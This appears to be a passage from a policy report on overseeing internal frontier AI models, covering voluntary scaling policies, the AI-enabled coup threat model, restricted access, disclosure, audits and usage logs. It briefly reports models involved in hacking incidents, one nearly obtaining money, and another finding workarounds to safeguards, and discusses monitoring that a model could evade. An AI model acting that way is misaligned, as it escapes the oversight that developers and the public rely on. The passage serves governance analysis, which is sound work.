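| White House Accord | Signed; not legally binding | The company's promise | Depends on what the auditors may examine |

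Companies also set rules for themselves. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, the basis for the August risk report, "a voluntary framework". The policy goes further than most laws because it led the company to tell the public about Model 2. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and introduced three new versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The August report also lists a change to the threshold for automated AI research, the subject on which METR later disagreed with the company.

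### Exclusive access and power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a country. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do these people's work, the coup's leaders need fewer willing people. The essay identifies three ways this could happen: an AI workforce might be loyal to its institution's leaders, someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities.

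Exclusive access matters most here because a group whose model is far better at hacking, designing weapons or planning could act before others knew what was possible. Davidson and colleagues think automated AI research would make such an advantage more likely, because a developer with a small lead could use its best model to extend that lead quickly. The people with access might be a company's executives, or officials who had pressured the company.

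This argument is stronger when the gap is larger. A lead of about a month, which Model 2 may have had, would give a company little time, and several rivals are close behind. A year's lead at double the usual pace would be far more dangerous. Released models can also add to the danger, because filters such as Fable 5's leave the developer's staff and vetted partners with abilities that the public doesn't get.

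Trusted-access programmes reduce this concentration somewhat, because hundreds of organisations with a restricted model can check one another in a way that a few executives can't. But these programmes cover only particular subjects and exclude the newest internal models, and the developer can withdraw access.

There is also a strong case for holding some models back. Anthropic decided to sell Mythos 5 in restricted form, and its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So far, filters have slowed expert attackers but not stopped them. With a stronger model, a single successful jailbreak could cause great harm, and the company could do nothing about it afterwards.

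The cryptography findings show how delaying a release can give defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, and in critical systems earlier, rather than several years from now. If they had released the models or methods in December, attackers could have started work before most organisations had replaced anything. But the two companies point out that other laboratories may make the same discoveries, so the delay helps only if defenders use it to replace vulnerable cryptography.

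A company can share a model's discoveries without releasing the model. For example, it can tell the owners of a vulnerable system about a flaw the model found. Some of the people Mills interviewed favour a broader form of this, in which the strongest models stay inside the leading companies and outsiders get access only through finished products for science, business and other fields. Patients could still benefit from a new drug designed by an internal model. But the companies would decide which problems to work on, and their lead over everyone else would keep growing.

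Keeping a model inside a company protects against misuse by customers, but not against other dangers. Thieves can steal weights that no customer has used, and the incidents of 2026 happened during internal work or testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

### Disclosure, audits, logs and limits on access

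Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy. A company can publish what its best internal model can do, how many people use it and what has gone wrong, without revealing how it works. thezvi was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now values them, because the August report revealed alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. Too much detail could help rivals or thieves, though. Reports also go out of date quickly, and the August report was 30 days behind when it appeared.

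Its readers also have to trust the company's account. Four months after launching Mythos Preview, Anthropic had still not satisfied members of Congress who were investigating the hacking incidents. In a letter to the company on 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had "yet to release the relevant logs". A follow-up letter from the same office listed unanswered questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach and how close one model had come to obtaining money.

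An outside audit can test such claims, but its value depends on what the auditor may see. METR has worked under several arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of AI agents used inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR had far more data than in October and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic had.

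Audits can also be slow. That November review appeared 113 days after the date the risk report covers, when Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 and was four days from releasing Fable 5.2. Audits at fixed intervals are therefore better suited to checking a company's controls than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to use. To judge a model's safety, an auditor would need access before staff begin to use it widely. An outsider could join the internal review that Anthropic already conducts before such use.

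Auditors can only investigate what was recorded, so they need usage logs that show who used which version, with what permissions, and what the model did. Anthropic found the hacking incidents months later because it had kept such records, but it had none of the contractors' chats. A sensible rule would prevent the control that removes a safeguard from also switching off logging, and would require at least one copy of the logs to be kept where neither the model nor the people it works for can reach it.

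Logs are also the most direct protection against the danger Davidson and colleagues describe, because a few people secretly using a model to gain power would leave a record. But logs raise privacy concerns for staff, and reviewing hundreds of millions of records requires AI. If the AI reviewer is the same model that produced the records, or a closely related model, it may share the faults it is supposed to detect.

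Limits on helpful-only versions address a narrower problem, which is that these versions are the most useful ones to a dishonest employee. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards to apply to internal users too, including senior ones. A company could require two people to approve each use, confine the version to isolated computers and end access when the test is over.

Strict limits would have drawbacks for safety, because they would slow the tests of dangerous abilities that these versions exist for. They would also do little to prevent Mythos 5.1's workarounds, which happened during ordinary use of the finished model. In the four hacking incidents, effective isolation would have helped more than strict limits.

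All these remedies depend on outsiders knowing which models exist. Employees may be the only people who can reveal a model that a company has left out of its reports, and Mills's article relied on people willing to describe internal debates. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain managers. It doesn't give the same protection to everyone who works with an internal model, or to an employee who talks to a journalist.
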